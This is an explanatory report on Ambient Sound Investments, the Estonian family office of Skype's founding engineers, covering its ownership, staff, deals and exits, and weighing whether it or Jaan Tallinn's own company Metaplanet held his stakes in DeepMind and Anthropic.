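# Ambient Sound Investments and Jaan Tallinn's stakes in DeepMind and Anthropic

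## Who founded, owns and runs Ambient Sound Investments

Ambient Sound Investments (ASI) is a private investment company in Tallinn, Estonia. Toivo Annus, Ahti Heinla, Priit Kasesalu and Jaan Tallinn, four engineers who built the internet telephone service Skype, founded it in 2003. It manages the money from the sale of their Skype shares to eBay and had assets of about €187 million at the end of 2024.

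Ambient Sound Investments (ASI), a firm of about ten people in Estonia, comes up in the history of AI because its co-founder Jaan Tallinn invested early in DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google later bought, and in Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Tallinn also has a company of his own, Metaplanet Holdings, so his name on a deal does not establish whose money was invested. That depends partly on what kind of company ASI is and who owns and runs it.

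### From Skype stake to investment company

Ambient Sound Investments says that four founding engineers created it as an equal partnership to hold their minority stake in Skype. The credit-information firm Dun & Bradstreet lists the company's registration date as 21 July 2003 in *Ambient Sound Investments OÜ*. OÜ stands for *osaühing*, the Estonian form of private limited company.

At first, ASI held only Skype shares. In September 2005 eBay agreed to buy Skype for a reported $2.6 billion, and at the end of that year ASI sold its shares to eBay. The four engineers then used the cash to turn ASI into an investment firm. *A Technology-focused Angel Investor* (Kirihata, 2016), a case study that draws on an interview with Tallinn, dates the start of ASI's investing to the end of 2005 and its first investment, in an Estonian semiconductor start-up, to March 2006.

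ASI was registered more than two years before the sale, although short accounts sometimes say the engineers founded it afterwards to pool their proceeds. ASI and Kirihata both count four founders, but some accounts give three and leave out Annus. The omission is understandable, because he died in July 2020 and Regia's *Ambient Sound Investments OÜ*, a company-data extract of 15 June 2026, lists only Heinla, Tallinn and Kasesalu as founders. The Estonian rich lists *Eesti Rikaste TOP 500* (2011) and *Rikaste TOP 500* (2012) both name all four men as ASI's owners.

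### Why it is a family office

Most firms that buy into start-ups are venture capital firms, which invest other people's money. Young companies raise capital by selling new shares in successive rounds, called Series A, Series B and so on. An investor who buys in an early round usually waits years for an exit, the sale of the stake, which most often happens when another company buys the whole firm. A venture firm has limited time to wait because its backers want their money back. Kirihata puts the usual limit at ten years.

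Tallinn told Kirihata in 2015 that ASI invests only its founders' funds and does not have to raise money from outsiders, so it has no deadline for selling its investments. For example, it held a stake in the Estonian vehicle-tracking company Oskando for nearly twelve years, from April 2006 to early 2018. ASI calls itself "a family-office type of team". A family office manages the money of one or a few families or founders and takes none from outside investors.

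The company's audited figures largely support Tallinn's description, with one small exception. In Ambient Sound Investments' consolidated annual report for 2017, *Konsolideeritud majandusaasta aruanne*, the management states that all of ASI's investments came out of its own equity of €93 million. Nearly all of that equity was profit that the owners had left in the company; they took out only about €2 million a year in dividends. However, a subsidiary, ASI Private Equity, had sold bonds to a limited circle of investors, and the bonds' value rose and fell with the subsidiary's assets. At the end of 2017, investors outside the group held 18,216 of these bonds at about €32 each, or some €580,000 in a group with €111 million of assets. The group therefore did have a little outside money, but unlike investors in a venture fund, the bondholders could ask for repayment at 90 days' notice.

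Companies connected with ASI's owners also held roughly €9 million of the group's bonds. During 2017 ASI lent €4.3 million to such companies, which the report does not name, and at the end of the year they owed it €3.2 million including interest. The loans show that ASI could finance an owner's company without itself buying whatever that company bought, which matters when tracing a founder's investments. The accounts don't connect the loans to an AI company, and by 2017 Google had owned DeepMind for three years.

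### The founders and the staff

Kirihata describes how the founders divided the work around 2015. Annus, who had run Skype's engineering organisation in Estonia and done its hiring, built up ASI's technology investing after leaving Skype. Heinla, Skype's lead technical architect, did technical reviews of companies that ASI might invest in. Kasesalu, a specialist in cryptography and data communication, helped assess every technology investment. Tallinn worked on the overall strategy for researching and reviewing potential investments.

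All four also had interests elsewhere. Annus began investing on his own account in 2011, in online retail, drones and payments. Heinla co-founded Starship Technologies, which makes delivery robots. Tallinn co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute, which study or campaign on risks to human survival. In the March 2026 version of Ambient Sound Investments' staff list, *Team*, Annus appears "in memoriam" and the other three are each described as taking part in investment decisions. The list uses the same sentence for all three, so it gives little idea of how much time each spends on the company.

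Tauno Tats, the chief executive, is the only member of the management board, so none of the founders is on it. He has held the seat since June 2007 and can sign for the company alone. He came from the Estonian Ministry of Finance, where he was a vice-chancellor and oversaw the merger of the tax and customs boards. He also manages the firm's private equity (stakes in unlisted, usually more mature companies) and its real assets, such as land and buildings.

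In September 2008 ASI hired a second vice-chancellor from the same ministry, Margus Uudam, as head of venture capital investment. He was responsible for all direct investments, from finding new projects to developing existing ones. He is no longer on the staff list, and nobody on it in 2026 has venture capital as a stated duty. Arko Kadajane manages the portfolio of listed shares and has the main role in overall strategy. Kaspar Daljajev researches listed companies and looks at potential private equity investments.

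Other staff serve the founders as much as the firm, which is typical of a family office. Triin Tammai is the founders' personal assistant and helps with their private projects. Keiu Heinpalu, the legal counsel since 2006, also advises the founders on "any legal issues". Regia's *Metaplanet Holdings OÜ*, a June 2025 extract on Tallinn's own company, lists her as a procurator, a person with authority to sign on a company's behalf. Metaplanet also has the same street address as ASI. Neither fact is strong evidence that the two companies share investments, because a family office exists partly to provide its owners with legal help and office space.

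### How large it is

According to the 2011 rich list, ASI had invested 39 percent of its assets by the end of 2010, with 178 million kroons in venture capital and 378 million kroons in listed shares. At the fixed exchange rate of the time, that implies total assets of about €91 million. Kirihata's figures for the middle of the decade are over €100 million and about ten people.

The table combines ASI's own accounts for 2016 and 2017, a press figure for 2018, and later totals from Regia. Profits for 2020 to 2023 come from Dun & Bradstreet.

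| End of year | Total assets (€ million) | Profit or loss for the year (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 106.0 | 7.7 |
| 2017 | 111.3 | 4.7 |
| 2018 | 131 | not available |
| 2020 | 139.2 | 4.7 |
| 2021 | 200.9 | 28.0 |
| 2022 | 166.8 | −14.5 |
| 2023 | 178.9 | 2.6 |
| 2024 | 186.5 | not available |

The 2018 figure has a reported growth rate of 17.5 percent, which is consistent with the audited total for the year before. Profit explains less than half of the jump in 2021, and these summary figures do not show where the rest came from.

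ASI had ten employees in the first quarter of 2026. Its staff has hardly changed in size while its assets have nearly doubled. The 2017 accounts list 37 employees, but that figure covers the whole group, which then included a hotel and restaurant business.

### Who owns it now

A company can have two kinds of owner. The holder of record is the person or company listed in the share register. The beneficial owner is the person who ultimately controls the shares and profits from them. If an engineer puts his shares into a holding company, the holding company becomes the holder of record and he remains the beneficial owner.

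Regia's extract lists five of ASI's shareholders of record, who together hold about 5 percent of its shares. Tats holds 2.44 percent, three other staff members hold less than 1 percent between them, and ASI itself holds 1.79 percent. The extract does not list the holders of the other 95 percent.

The company's accounts give some information about that missing block. ASI has two classes of share. At the end of 2016 there were four A shares, consistent with an equal partnership of four, and a few tiny B shares. A year later, after ASI had raised the face value of its capital to about €1 million, three of the A shares were still whole, at roughly €250,000 each, but the fourth had been split into two smaller ones. The accounts do not identify its holder. The B class seems to be for employees, who receive options that they can turn into a small shareholding after at least three years. Nasdaq CSD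 (2025), a notice from the securities depository, records a further issue of B shares with a face value of €12,732, which ASI decided on in December 2024.

ASI's capital in June 2026 was €1,054,234, of which €53,928 belonged to the five holders shown. The remaining €1,000,306 is almost exactly the face value of the A shares in 2017. The founders' original block is therefore most likely intact, and ASI has probably not sold a large holding to a newcomer by issuing shares. The figures don't show who holds each part of the block today.

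Annus's share, or much of it, evidently stayed in his family. Regia lists five beneficial owners, all with direct holdings, and four of them are named Annus. Three are younger members of the family, two of them still under 18, whose entries date from 13 April 2021, nine months after his death. The fourth is Jekaterina Annus, whose entry dates from March 2026. The extract doesn't show how large each person's share is or what changed in March 2026.

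The fifth beneficial owner listed is Heinla, whose entry dates from October 2018. Tallinn and Kasesalu are not listed, but that is only weak evidence that they have sold, because Regia shows at most five entries per list, newest first. For instance, it counts eleven companies in which ASI has a holding but shows only five. If Tallinn and Kasesalu entered the register when Heinla did, their entries could easily have been cut off. However, Regia also notes two beneficial owners whose entries have ended, without naming them. One may well be Annus, and the other could be anyone, including Tallinn.

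Other evidence suggests that Tallinn is still an owner. ASI described him in 2026 as a founder who takes part in its decisions. Baltic News' *Paper*, an undated summary of the rich list in the Estonian business daily Äripäev, lists ASI first among the three companies it associates with him, ahead of Metaplanet Holdings and a firm it calls Soft Park Investments. Metaplanet's list of holdings from June 2025 does not include ASI, but this rules out only ownership through Metaplanet. Tallinn could hold his share in his own name, as Heinla does, or through another company. He probably still has a share, but the public evidence does not establish this or show the share's size.

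Even a full quarter of ASI would be worth less than €47 million on the 2024 figures, a modest part of his fortune, which Äripäev put at €644 million.

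## How Ambient Sound Investments chose companies and what it bought

Kirihata describes a five-step process for choosing ASI's investments. Basically all the members, meaning the whole firm including employees, had to approve an investment, so a founder could not spend ASI's money on a start-up just because he liked it. This account comes from Kirihata's interviews with a former ASI investment manager in August 2014 and with Tallinn in March 2015. Kirihata also used those interviews and the firm's website to compile tables of ASI's deals.

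### The five steps

Every member took part in the first look at a company. If the product or service excited them, Tallinn said, they could go straight to the second step, an analysis of the proposal. This covered the management team, technology, finances, business model, customers and strategic partners, and the members met the team in person where necessary.

The third step was the term sheet, a short document that sets out the price and main conditions of an investment before anyone signs a full contract. All the members met to discuss what the business was worth, how much to invest and on what terms. In the fourth step, due diligence, they checked the value of the technology and the business and reviewed legal matters. Finally, ASI signed a shareholders' agreement with the entrepreneurs and any other investors. At each step, ASI asked the company several rounds of questions and talked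 to the company's customers, partners and other backers.

ASI found companies by word of mouth and at start-up exhibitions and conferences that its staff and founders attended. It did not advertise. According to the former manager, 350 to 400 companies from all over the world applied each year, and ASI invested in only a few. Kirihata's tables show eleven new investments in 2008, the busiest year, or about 3 percent of applicants if as many companies applied that year.

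ASI wanted young companies with research and development at the core of the business, their own intellectual property and founders who hoped to lead their field worldwide. Tallinn told Kirihata that ASI backed the best people and ideas and tried not to limit itself to one technology or region. It typically invested €0.5 million to €2 million per company, took about 25 percent of the shares and sought at least one board seat. It avoided becoming the largest shareholder out of respect for management's independence, although it occasionally took more than half of a very young company that strongly requested it. It was still an active owner and often took part in replacing chief executives and board members.

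Tallinn said that ASI sometimes invested in technology companies that one of its founders had already set up, once all the members had approved. A founder who couldn't persuade the others would presumably have had to use his own money, though Kirihata doesn't describe such a case.

### The early deals

Kirihata counts 28 companies that ASI bought into or helped set up between March 2006 and April 2010. The tables give a price for ten of these investments. Where they also give ASI's share of the company, dividing the price by that share gives a rough value for the whole company just after the deal. This assumes that ASI bought its entire stake at once and that the shares were newly issued.

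| Date | Company | Business | ASI paid | Share | Implied value of company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2006 | Clifton | Semiconductors, Estonia | $2 million | not given | – |
| April 2006 | Oskando | Vehicle tracking, Estonia | €200,000 | 42% | €0.48 million |
| May 2006 | Modesat | Radio modems, Estonia | €500,000 | one third | €1.5 million |
| November 2006 | Evikon MCI | Sensors, Estonia | 1.5 million kroons (€96,000) | 22% | €0.44 million |
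| December 2006 | MarkIT | IT purchasing, Estonia | €2 million | not given | – |
| January 2007 | Celecure | Drug development, Estonia | €1.6 million | 26% | €6.2 million |
| January 2008 | Egeen | Clinical trials, US | $250,000 | not given | – |
| February 2008 | LogneX | Stock-keeping software, Russia | $200,000 | 30% | $0.67 million |
| March 2008 | Versita | Scientific publishing, Poland | €400,000 | 20% | €2.0 million |
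| August 2008 | AirDio Wireless | Handheld components, Taiwan | €200,000 | 14% | €1.4 million |

Six of the ten cheques were below Tallinn's usual minimum of €0.5 million. He gave that figure more than six years after the last of these deals, and may have meant ASI's total investment in a company over several rounds. Evertiq's *Skype founders invests in Estonian sensor firm* independently supports the record of the smallest cheque, reporting a payment of about $125,000 for 23 percent of Evikon, which is nearly the same deal. It also names Annus as ASI's chief executive at the time. The former manager's figure for the typical stake fits these deals better than the price range does. ASI took an average of 26 percent across the nine deals with a stated share, two of which have no stated price.

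In October 2006, ASI co-founded a company, Guardtime, with two Estonian information-security experts. Guardtime's technology attaches a time stamp to a digital file so that its owner can prove when the file was created and that nobody has altered it. ASI made its first American investment in June 2007, in the video-sharing site Blip.tv. In February 2009, it bought a stake in Mendeley, a British service for managing and sharing research papers. Kirihata doesn't give the amount of either investment.

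### Modesat, from purchase to sale

Modesat is the best publicly documented of ASI's early investments. It was founded in Tallinn in 2005 and designed modems for the wireless links that connect mobile-phone masts to the rest of the network. It had ten employees when ASI bought a third of it, mainly to help it expand abroad. ASI later used its contacts to find Modesat a new chief technology officer, an experienced executive from the Skype group.

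On 17 September 2012 the American chipmaker Xilinx (2012) announced that it had acquired substantially all of Modesat's assets. All fifteen employees moved to Xilinx, and the offices in Tallinn and San Diego stayed open. Kirihata counts the sale among ASI's most successful, but neither company disclosed the price. ArcticStartup reports that the Estonian Development Fund had also invested in Modesat, so ASI's one-third stake may have shrunk by the time of the sale. ASI's return on its €500,000 can't be calculated without the price and its final share.

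ASI's first exit came four years before this deal, when MyHeritage, an online family history service, bought the London start-up Kindo. The press release about the later deal called it ASI's first exit, and ArcticStartup corrected the claim because ASI had already sold Versita and LogneX.

### The other exits

The next table combines Kirihata's dates with the exits Ambient Sound Investments listed in *Venture Capital* as of December 2025.

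| Company | ASI invested | Buyer | Sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kindo | February 2008 | MyHeritage | September 2008 |
| LogneX | February 2008 | 1C | May 2011 |
| Versita | March 2008 | De Gruyter | January 2012 |
| Mendeley | February 2009 | Elsevier | April 2013 |
| Armorize (web security) | June 2009 | Proofpoint | August 2013 |
| Guardtime | October 2006 | its management | 2013 |
| Blip.tv | June 2007 | Maker Studios | 2013 |
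| Wahanda (health and beauty bookings) | July 2008 | Recruit Holdings | 2015 |
| MarkIT | December 2006 | its management | 2016 |
| Senseg (touch technology) | May 2008 | O-Film | 2016 |
| Oskando | April 2006 | Fleet Complete | 2018 |

ASI also sold Pryte, a Finnish mobile-data service, to Facebook, and an online grocer in Singapore to Lazada. Neither ASI's list nor Kirihata's tables give a sale price for any of these companies. ASI states returns only for the whole group, including shares, bonds and property. It gives a return on equity of 9 percent in 2016 and 5 percent in 2017.

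Kirihata records the sale of Oskando to Track24 Group in January 2011, but Ambient Sound Investments' accounts for 2017 show that ASI still owned half of EcoFleet Holding, the parent of the renamed Oskando business, at the end of that year. Another of Kirihata's tables lists EcoFleet as an active investment, so the 2011 deal may have covered only part of the business. The accounts value the half share at €6.45 million, an estimate based on comparable companies. That is 32 times the original €200,000, but ASI's return can't be calculated from these figures because ASI may have invested more over the years and the accounts don't give the price that Fleet Complete paid.

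The sale of Kindo to MyHeritage may not have been a full exit for ASI either. Kirihata lists MyHeritage as an active ASI holding, with no record of ASI buying into it, and ASI's own list includes an Israeli family-history service that ASI sold in 2020. Most likely, MyHeritage paid for Kindo at least partly in its own shares, and ASI kept them for twelve years.

ASI was free to wait, but it sold most of these companies within the ten years that an ordinary venture fund would have allowed. The main exceptions are Oskando, the MyHeritage shares and the American games developer FlowPlay, which it held from 2008 to 2021. Frenzoo, a Hong Kong games company, was still on the list after eighteen years.

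Some of the money was probably lost. Clifton, the first and one of the largest investments, closed in 2016. The list of exits gives no buyer or date for two other companies. Eleven of Kirihata's 28 companies, including Celecure, aren't on ASI's list, and Kirihata names no buyer for any of them. The published exits therefore make ASI's choices look more successful than they were.

### Into funds, shares and land

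ASI says its first venture portfolio, from 2005 to 2011, consisted only of direct investments. It now invests mainly through early-stage venture capital funds, though it might still buy into "a small number of exceptional late stage opportunities". The funds' managers choose the companies, so ASI no longer applies the five steps to each start-up.

The change was well under way by 2017, when ASI had six direct venture holdings and stakes in three venture funds: Karma Ventures in Europe, and Neoteny 3 and the 1517 Fund in the United States. It put more money into the funds that year and made no new venture investments. The 2025 list adds a second 1517 fund, a Singapore firm and Plural, a European investment firm run by former company founders. Vestbee's investor-database entry, *Ambient Sound Investments*, identifies the Singapore firm as Golden Gate Ventures.

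At the end of 2010, ASI already held twice as much in listed shares as in venture capital. In 2017, the rise in value of its listed shares accounted for €7.2 million of the group's €8.8 million in investment gains. Arko Kadajane, who manages the shares, uses value investing, looking for shares that are cheap relative to the underlying business. He buys in any sector except those that ASI considers unethical.

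Most of ASI's other holdings are in or near Estonia, and at the end of 2017 more than half of its investments were in the Baltic states. ASI's *Private Equity*, from February 2026, lists direct stakes in the Estonian bank LHV and in Eleport, an electric-car business, along with five funds that lend to or buy stakes in more mature companies. ASI was also a minority owner of the wind-farm company Nelja Energia until Enefit Green bought it in 2018. A lead-battery recycling plant in Russia that ASI had invested in closed in 2017. In its accounts for that year, ASI valued its 18 percent stake in a lead-battery recycler, almost certainly the same project, at zero.

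ASI prefers to be a major shareholder when it invests in land and buildings. According to its April 2026 list, *Real Assets*, it has invested in about 5,500 hectares of Estonian farmland and forest, a Baltic commercial property fund and Ammende Villa, an Art Nouveau hotel in Pärnu. It also has a stake in Eesti Killustik, which runs ten quarries.

### The technology holdings in 2025 and 2026

ASI still listed six direct venture investments in December 2025: Starship Technologies, Frenzoo, the lidar maker Luminar, the Estonian freight-document service Waybiller, a Thai fashion brand, and an American company whose software combines microscopy with artificial intelligence and robotics. Lidar is a laser sensor that self-driving cars use to measure distance.

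The fashion brand is probably Pomelo. StartupIntros' *Ambient Sound Investments* lists ASI and Toivo Annus as separate investors in Pomelo's $52 million Series C of September 2019. If the entry is right, an ASI founder such as Annus could invest his own money alongside the company's and be a separate shareholder.

Databases mention Starship more often than any other ASI holding, and ASI's list confirms the holding. Heinla founded the company in 2014 with Janus Friis, another Skype co-founder, and it had about 2,700 delivery robots by October 2025, according to Sánchez Baquedano (2025), in *Starship Technologies nets $50M Series C to grow autonomous delivery network*. Plural led the $50 million Series C, and Karma took part. Plural had first invested in 2024, according to its *Why we invested in Starship*. ASI may therefore also own a little of Starship indirectly through these two outside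 firms, if its money is in the funds that bought the shares. ASI's list doesn't give the size of its direct stake.

Other database claims conflict with ASI's own documents. Altss' *Ambient Sound Investments* reports no confirmed commitments to outside funds, although ASI names several on its website. It also lists a police-station property in Tallinn among ASI's assets, but ASI's accounts record that soon after the end of 2017 it sold a building there that the Police and Border Guard Board rented. Altss describes ASI as the vehicle for Jaan Tallinn's donations to AI-safety organisations and includes that support among its "confirmed positions". However, ASI's asset lists contain no such organisation, and its staff page presents the giving as Tallinn's own. A database entry that ties ASI to one of Tallinn's AI interests is therefore weak evidence unless something else supports it.

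ASI's lists include no company that develops general-purpose AI models. The closest direct holdings are the microscopy company and Starship, which use AI in their products. Neither DeepMind nor Anthropic appears in the lists or in Kirihata's tables. ASI has left at least eleven early investments off its website, so an omission there doesn't prove that it never invested. But the missing companies are obscure, and ASI advertises its sales to Facebook, Elsevier and Xilinx, so it would have had good reason to advertise a sale of DeepMind to Google. Indirect holdings are harder to rule out, because ASI names the funds it has invested in but not the companies those funds have bought.

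## Tallinn's own company Metaplanet and the DeepMind stake

Tallinn has had his own company, Metaplanet Holdings OÜ, for about as long as ASI has been an investment firm. Metaplanet dates from 18 January 2006, about four months after eBay agreed to buy Skype. (The Tokyo-listed bitcoin company Metaplanet is unrelated.) Tallinn could have bought his DeepMind shares through either ASI or his own company. He has written that his "investment fund" bought them, without naming it. Most of the evidence suggests that the fund was Metaplanet, but all of it is indirect.

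### Who controls Metaplanet

According to Regia, Tallinn holds €1,000,000 of Metaplanet's €1,000,079 share capital, or 99.99 percent. Karl-Rauno Miljand holds €46, and the company itself holds €33. Tallinn has been on the management board since the company began, and Miljand joined him in November 2022. Because Tallinn owns nearly all the shares, he doesn't need anyone else's agreement to invest, whereas ASI's members approve deals together. Metaplanet had three employees in early 2025.

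Some investor databases give 2011 as Metaplanet's founding year. The company's registration date rules that out, but Tallinn may have started using it to invest in start-ups around then. In 2011, ASI's first portfolio of direct venture investments ended and Annus began investing on his own account, so it would have been a natural time for Tallinn to do the same.

Metaplanet is now much larger than ASI. In the table, current assets are cash and anything else a company expects to turn into cash within a year.

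| End of year | Metaplanet's current assets (€ million) | Metaplanet's long-term assets (€ million) | Metaplanet's total (€ million) | ASI's total (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 27.3 | 68.9 | 96.3 | not available |
| 2020 | 33.0 | 117.7 | 150.7 | 139.2 |
| 2021 | 145.3 | 324.2 | 469.5 | 200.9 |
| 2022 | 31.0 | 440.4 | 471.4 | 166.8 |
| 2023 | 65.3 | 443.5 | 508.8 | 178.9 |

Metaplanet's total more than tripled in 2021, rising by €319 million. These summary figures don't show why. Its start-ups may have risen in value, or Tallinn may have put in more of his own money. Cryptocurrency may also have contributed, since prices rose steeply that year. Kahn (2020) reported in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* that Tallinn kept most of his personal wealth in cryptocurrency, but didn't say whether Metaplanet owned any.

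In 2022 Metaplanet's current assets fell by €114 million and its long-term assets rose by €116 million. The simplest explanation is that it spent short-term money on long-term holdings, although a loss on current assets and an unrelated gain on long-term ones would produce the same figures.

Metaplanet had not filed its 2024 accounts by 12 June 2025, and the 2023 total is probably a poor guide to Tallinn's wealth today. Äripäev's *Rikaste TOPi võitjal peitub portfellis teisigi suurte äride investeeringuid* (2026) put his fortune at €10.3 billion in September 2026, up from the newspaper's earlier figure of €644 million, after counting his stake in Anthropic for the first time.

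### What Metaplanet buys

Metaplanet mostly takes small stakes in young technology companies. Regia lists nine Estonian holdings, from 2 percent of the recruitment-software firm Teamscope to 44 percent of the messaging company Fleep, with a median of 5.6 percent. ASI took larger stakes in its early years, usually about a quarter of a start-up, and now leaves most of its venture investing to outside funds.

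The Estonian holdings are a small part of the portfolio. The investor database Pipeseed's *Metaplanet* lists more than 94 start-ups, most of them in the United States, Britain and Estonia, and gives artificial intelligence as one of the main themes. About 39 percent of the deals were in seed rounds and another 29 percent were in Series A, usually the next round. Metaplanet led 13 of the rounds.

Metaplanet's stake in Faculty, a London firm that builds machine-learning systems for companies and governments, has better support than a database entry. Kahn found in filings at Companies House, the UK company register, that Metaplanet owned just under 9 percent of the firm. Faculty was formerly called ASI Data Science. The initials it shared with Ambient Sound Investments appear to be a coincidence, but they could easily mislead someone looking for Ambient Sound Investments' AI holdings.

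Metaplanet was still investing directly in start-ups in 2025. StartupIntros' *metaplanet holdings* lists it as an investor in that year's rounds for the cargo-bike maker Vok Bikes, which raised $6 million, and the investing app Lightyear, which raised $23 million. The Lightyear entry names both Metaplanet and Jaan Tallinn. Either he also bought shares in his own name or the database counted one investment twice.

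### How Tallinn came to invest in DeepMind

Tallinn's interest in AI began with a worry about its dangers. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* traces it to March 2009, when he spent four hours at an airport restaurant in San Francisco with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of a research institute that studies the risks of advanced AI. That was before DeepMind was founded in 2010, although Kahn writes that investing in the company first prompted Tallinn's concern.

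Tallinn later told Semafor that his philosophy was to "displace money that doesn't care". He hoped to steer AI towards safety by taking up some of the room for investors in AI companies. He invested more than $100 million in over 100 start-ups, but by the time of the interview he thought the plan had failed.

Press accounts of these investments are not always reliable. For instance, Kahn calls Tallinn an early backer of OpenAI, but Semafor reports that he offered to support its safety research and put no money into the company.

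In a comment on an online forum, Tallinn wrote that he had not taken part in DeepMind's Series A, but that "my investment fund" had joined the Series B and Series C and ended up with about 1 percent of the company. He was correcting a sentence that could suggest he had invested in the Series A. Some accounts do place him in that round, alongside the American investor Peter Thiel.

DeepMind's filings fit his version. Companies House's *Filing history for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED (07386350)* records a share issue, most likely the Series A, on 25 February 2011, two days after Luke Nosek of Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, joined the board. Tallinn became a director on 23 December 2011, and DeepMind issued more shares five days later and again in January and February 2012, which would fit a Series B.

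Companies House also records a share issue on 2 December 2013. It could be part of the Series C, from which, according to Blockworks, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, was counting on raising $65 million. The filing titles give dates but don't name the rounds, so matching the share issues to Series B and C is an inference.

### His seat on the board

Companies House's *People for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED (07386350)* shows that Tallinn remained a director until 24 January 2014. The other directors left on the same day, and Google's representatives took over.

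DeepMind's other two founders, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, had joined the board on the same day as Tallinn, bringing it to five members: the three founders, Nosek and Tallinn. A sixth, the executive Bart Swanson, joined in June 2013. Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders* quotes a DeepMind spokesperson as saying that the founders always had a majority on the board. They had only half the seats after Swanson joined, although they may have had extra votes. Either way, Tallinn and the other outside directors could not outvote the founders.

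Board seats usually go to investors who own much more than 1 percent of a company. Elon Musk's trust owned about three times as much of DeepMind as Tallinn's fund did, but Musk was never a director. So DeepMind probably wanted Tallinn for something besides his money, such as his experience at Skype or his contacts among AI-safety researchers.

### What 1 percent was worth

Reports of what Google paid for DeepMind vary. Daily Research News' *Google Buys AI Start-Up DeepMind* (2014) gave $400 million to $500 million, The Information reported more than half a billion dollars, and Pulse gives about $600 million. One percent of the company would have been worth between $4 million and $6 million.

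Pulse took the main shareholdings at the time of the sale from an annual return, a form in which a British company reports its shares and shareholders. There were 16,406,358 shares, so a price of $600 million works out to about $36.57 a share. The row for Tallinn's fund is an estimate based on his own figure of about 1 percent.

| Shareholder | Shares | Part of company | Value at $600 million |
|---|---|---|---|
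| Founders Fund | 4,490,487 | 27.4% | $164 million |
| Demis Hassabis | 3,435,605 | 20.9% | $126 million |
| Mustafa Suleyman | 867,672 | 5.3% | $32 million |
| Shane Legg | 736,406 | 4.5% | $27 million |
| Elon Musk's trust | 505,051 | 3.1% | $18 million |
| Tallinn's fund | about 164,000 | about 1% | $6 million |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | 13,126 | 0.1% | $0.5 million |

These values are based on Google paying the same price for every share. Investors in later rounds often have the right to get their money back first, and employees' share options would have reduced everyone's portion a little. Tallinn hasn't said what his fund paid for its shares, so its profit is unknown.

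### Which company held the shares

Tallinn's phrase "my investment fund" fits Metaplanet, which he owns almost outright, better than ASI, which he set up with three equal partners. But neither company is strictly a fund, so he was speaking loosely and could conceivably have meant ASI.

The size of the stake is also evidence for Metaplanet, though weaker. At 1 percent, it is far below the quarter that ASI usually took and closer to Metaplanet's typical stake. However, by its Series B, DeepMind was probably too expensive for ASI to buy a quarter of it with its usual investment of up to €2 million, so if ASI did invest, it would have had to accept a much smaller share than usual.

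DeepMind's absence from Kirihata's list of ASI's deals proves little, because the list ends in April 2010, well before the Series B. ASI's website is stronger evidence that ASI had no stake, since it covers later investments and advertises sales to well-known buyers but doesn't mention one to Google. Kirihata also spoke to Tallinn fourteen months after Google bought DeepMind, and it would be strange for the case study to leave out ASI's part in that sale if ASI had one.

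The main evidence that ASI held the DeepMind stake is Tallinn's entry in DeepMind's list of directors, which gives his correspondence address as "Ambient Sound Investments, Toompuiestee 33b". A correspondence address is where a director receives official letters, and doesn't show who owns any shares. ASI's staff help the founders with their private projects and legal affairs, so Tallinn could easily have had his post sent there while Metaplanet held the stake.

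Tallinn has used Metaplanet to own part of Faculty, a London AI company, but Kahn reported this almost seven years after the DeepMind sale. Tallinn could also have held his DeepMind stake through another company, such as Soft Park Investments, which the Äripäev rich list associates with him. He could not have used his newer firm Metaware Capital, because Krediidiraportid's *Metaware Capital OÜ* gives its registration date as 26 March 2025.

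Metaplanet is therefore the most likely holder and ASI an unlikely one. The public evidence doesn't settle the matter, but DeepMind's old annual returns should. The return for 23 September 2013 includes a full list of shareholders, so it should name whoever bought Tallinn's Series B shares, but it predates the shares issued that December. Pulse's account of the shareholdings doesn't mention Tallinn or either of his companies.

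The two companies' 2014 accounts could provide a second check. At the exchange rate of the time, the sale would have brought in roughly €3 million to €4.4 million. ASI's profit in 2017 was €4.7 million, so a sale of that size should be easy to see in its accounts if ASI owned the shares.

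## Tallinn's Anthropic stake and who holds it

Tallinn's DeepMind shares were worth at most about $6 million when Google bought the company. His Anthropic shares were worth $18.3 billion, roughly 3,000 times as much, at the end of their first day of trading in November 2026. He almost certainly didn't buy them through ASI, but the public evidence doesn't settle whether he holds them in his own name, through Metaplanet or through another company.

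### How he came to lead the Series A

Tallinn met Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, through Yudkowsky's research institute, according to Semafor. The two met regularly while Amodei was at OpenAI working on the language models that led to ChatGPT. During the pandemic, Tallinn heard that Amodei was leaving to start a company and contacted him immediately. Tallinn wouldn't tell Semafor what they discussed. People familiar with the matter said Amodei and his colleagues started Anthropic partly because they thought OpenAI wasn't focused enough on safety.

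Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in January 2021, according to *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Tallinn led its $124 million Series A that year and joined the Series B in 2022. A lead investor usually negotiates the price and terms and often makes the largest investment. In November 2026, Giacomo Tognini of Forbes estimated that Tallinn had invested a total of $60 million. If so, he supplied less than half of the Series A.

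Tallinn took a seat on DeepMind's board but chose not to take one on Anthropic's. He wanted someone he trusted to represent his worries about AI, and argued for Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of Yudkowsky's institute who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

### What the stake is worth

Forbes valued the stake at $18.3 billion, using the first-day closing price of $97.17 on 19 November 2026. That works out to about 188 million shares. If they cost $60 million, Tallinn paid an average of $0.32 a share, and the stake was worth 305 times what he paid. Anthropic split its common stock ten for one in September 2026, so he would have paid about $3.19 per pre-split share.

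The table shows how the value of 188 million shares changed during 2026. The Series H price, from the last private round, comes from Lichtenberg. The price in the initial public offering (IPO), the company's first sale of shares to the public, comes from *Anthropic raises $107.3bn in the biggest IPO ever* (Stanciuc, 2026).

| Price | Per share | Value of the stake |
|---|---|---|
| Tallinn's average cost, 2021–22 | $0.32 | $60 million |
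| Series H, May–June 2026 | $58.90 | $11.1 billion |
| IPO, November 2026 | $83.00 | $15.6 billion |
| First-day close, 19 November 2026 | $97.17 | $18.3 billion |

The Information's *Why Anthropic’s VC Investors Aren’t Letting Go* supports the last step, reporting a first-day rise of 17 percent. It also reports that at least four venture capital firms stood to make at least ten times their investment.

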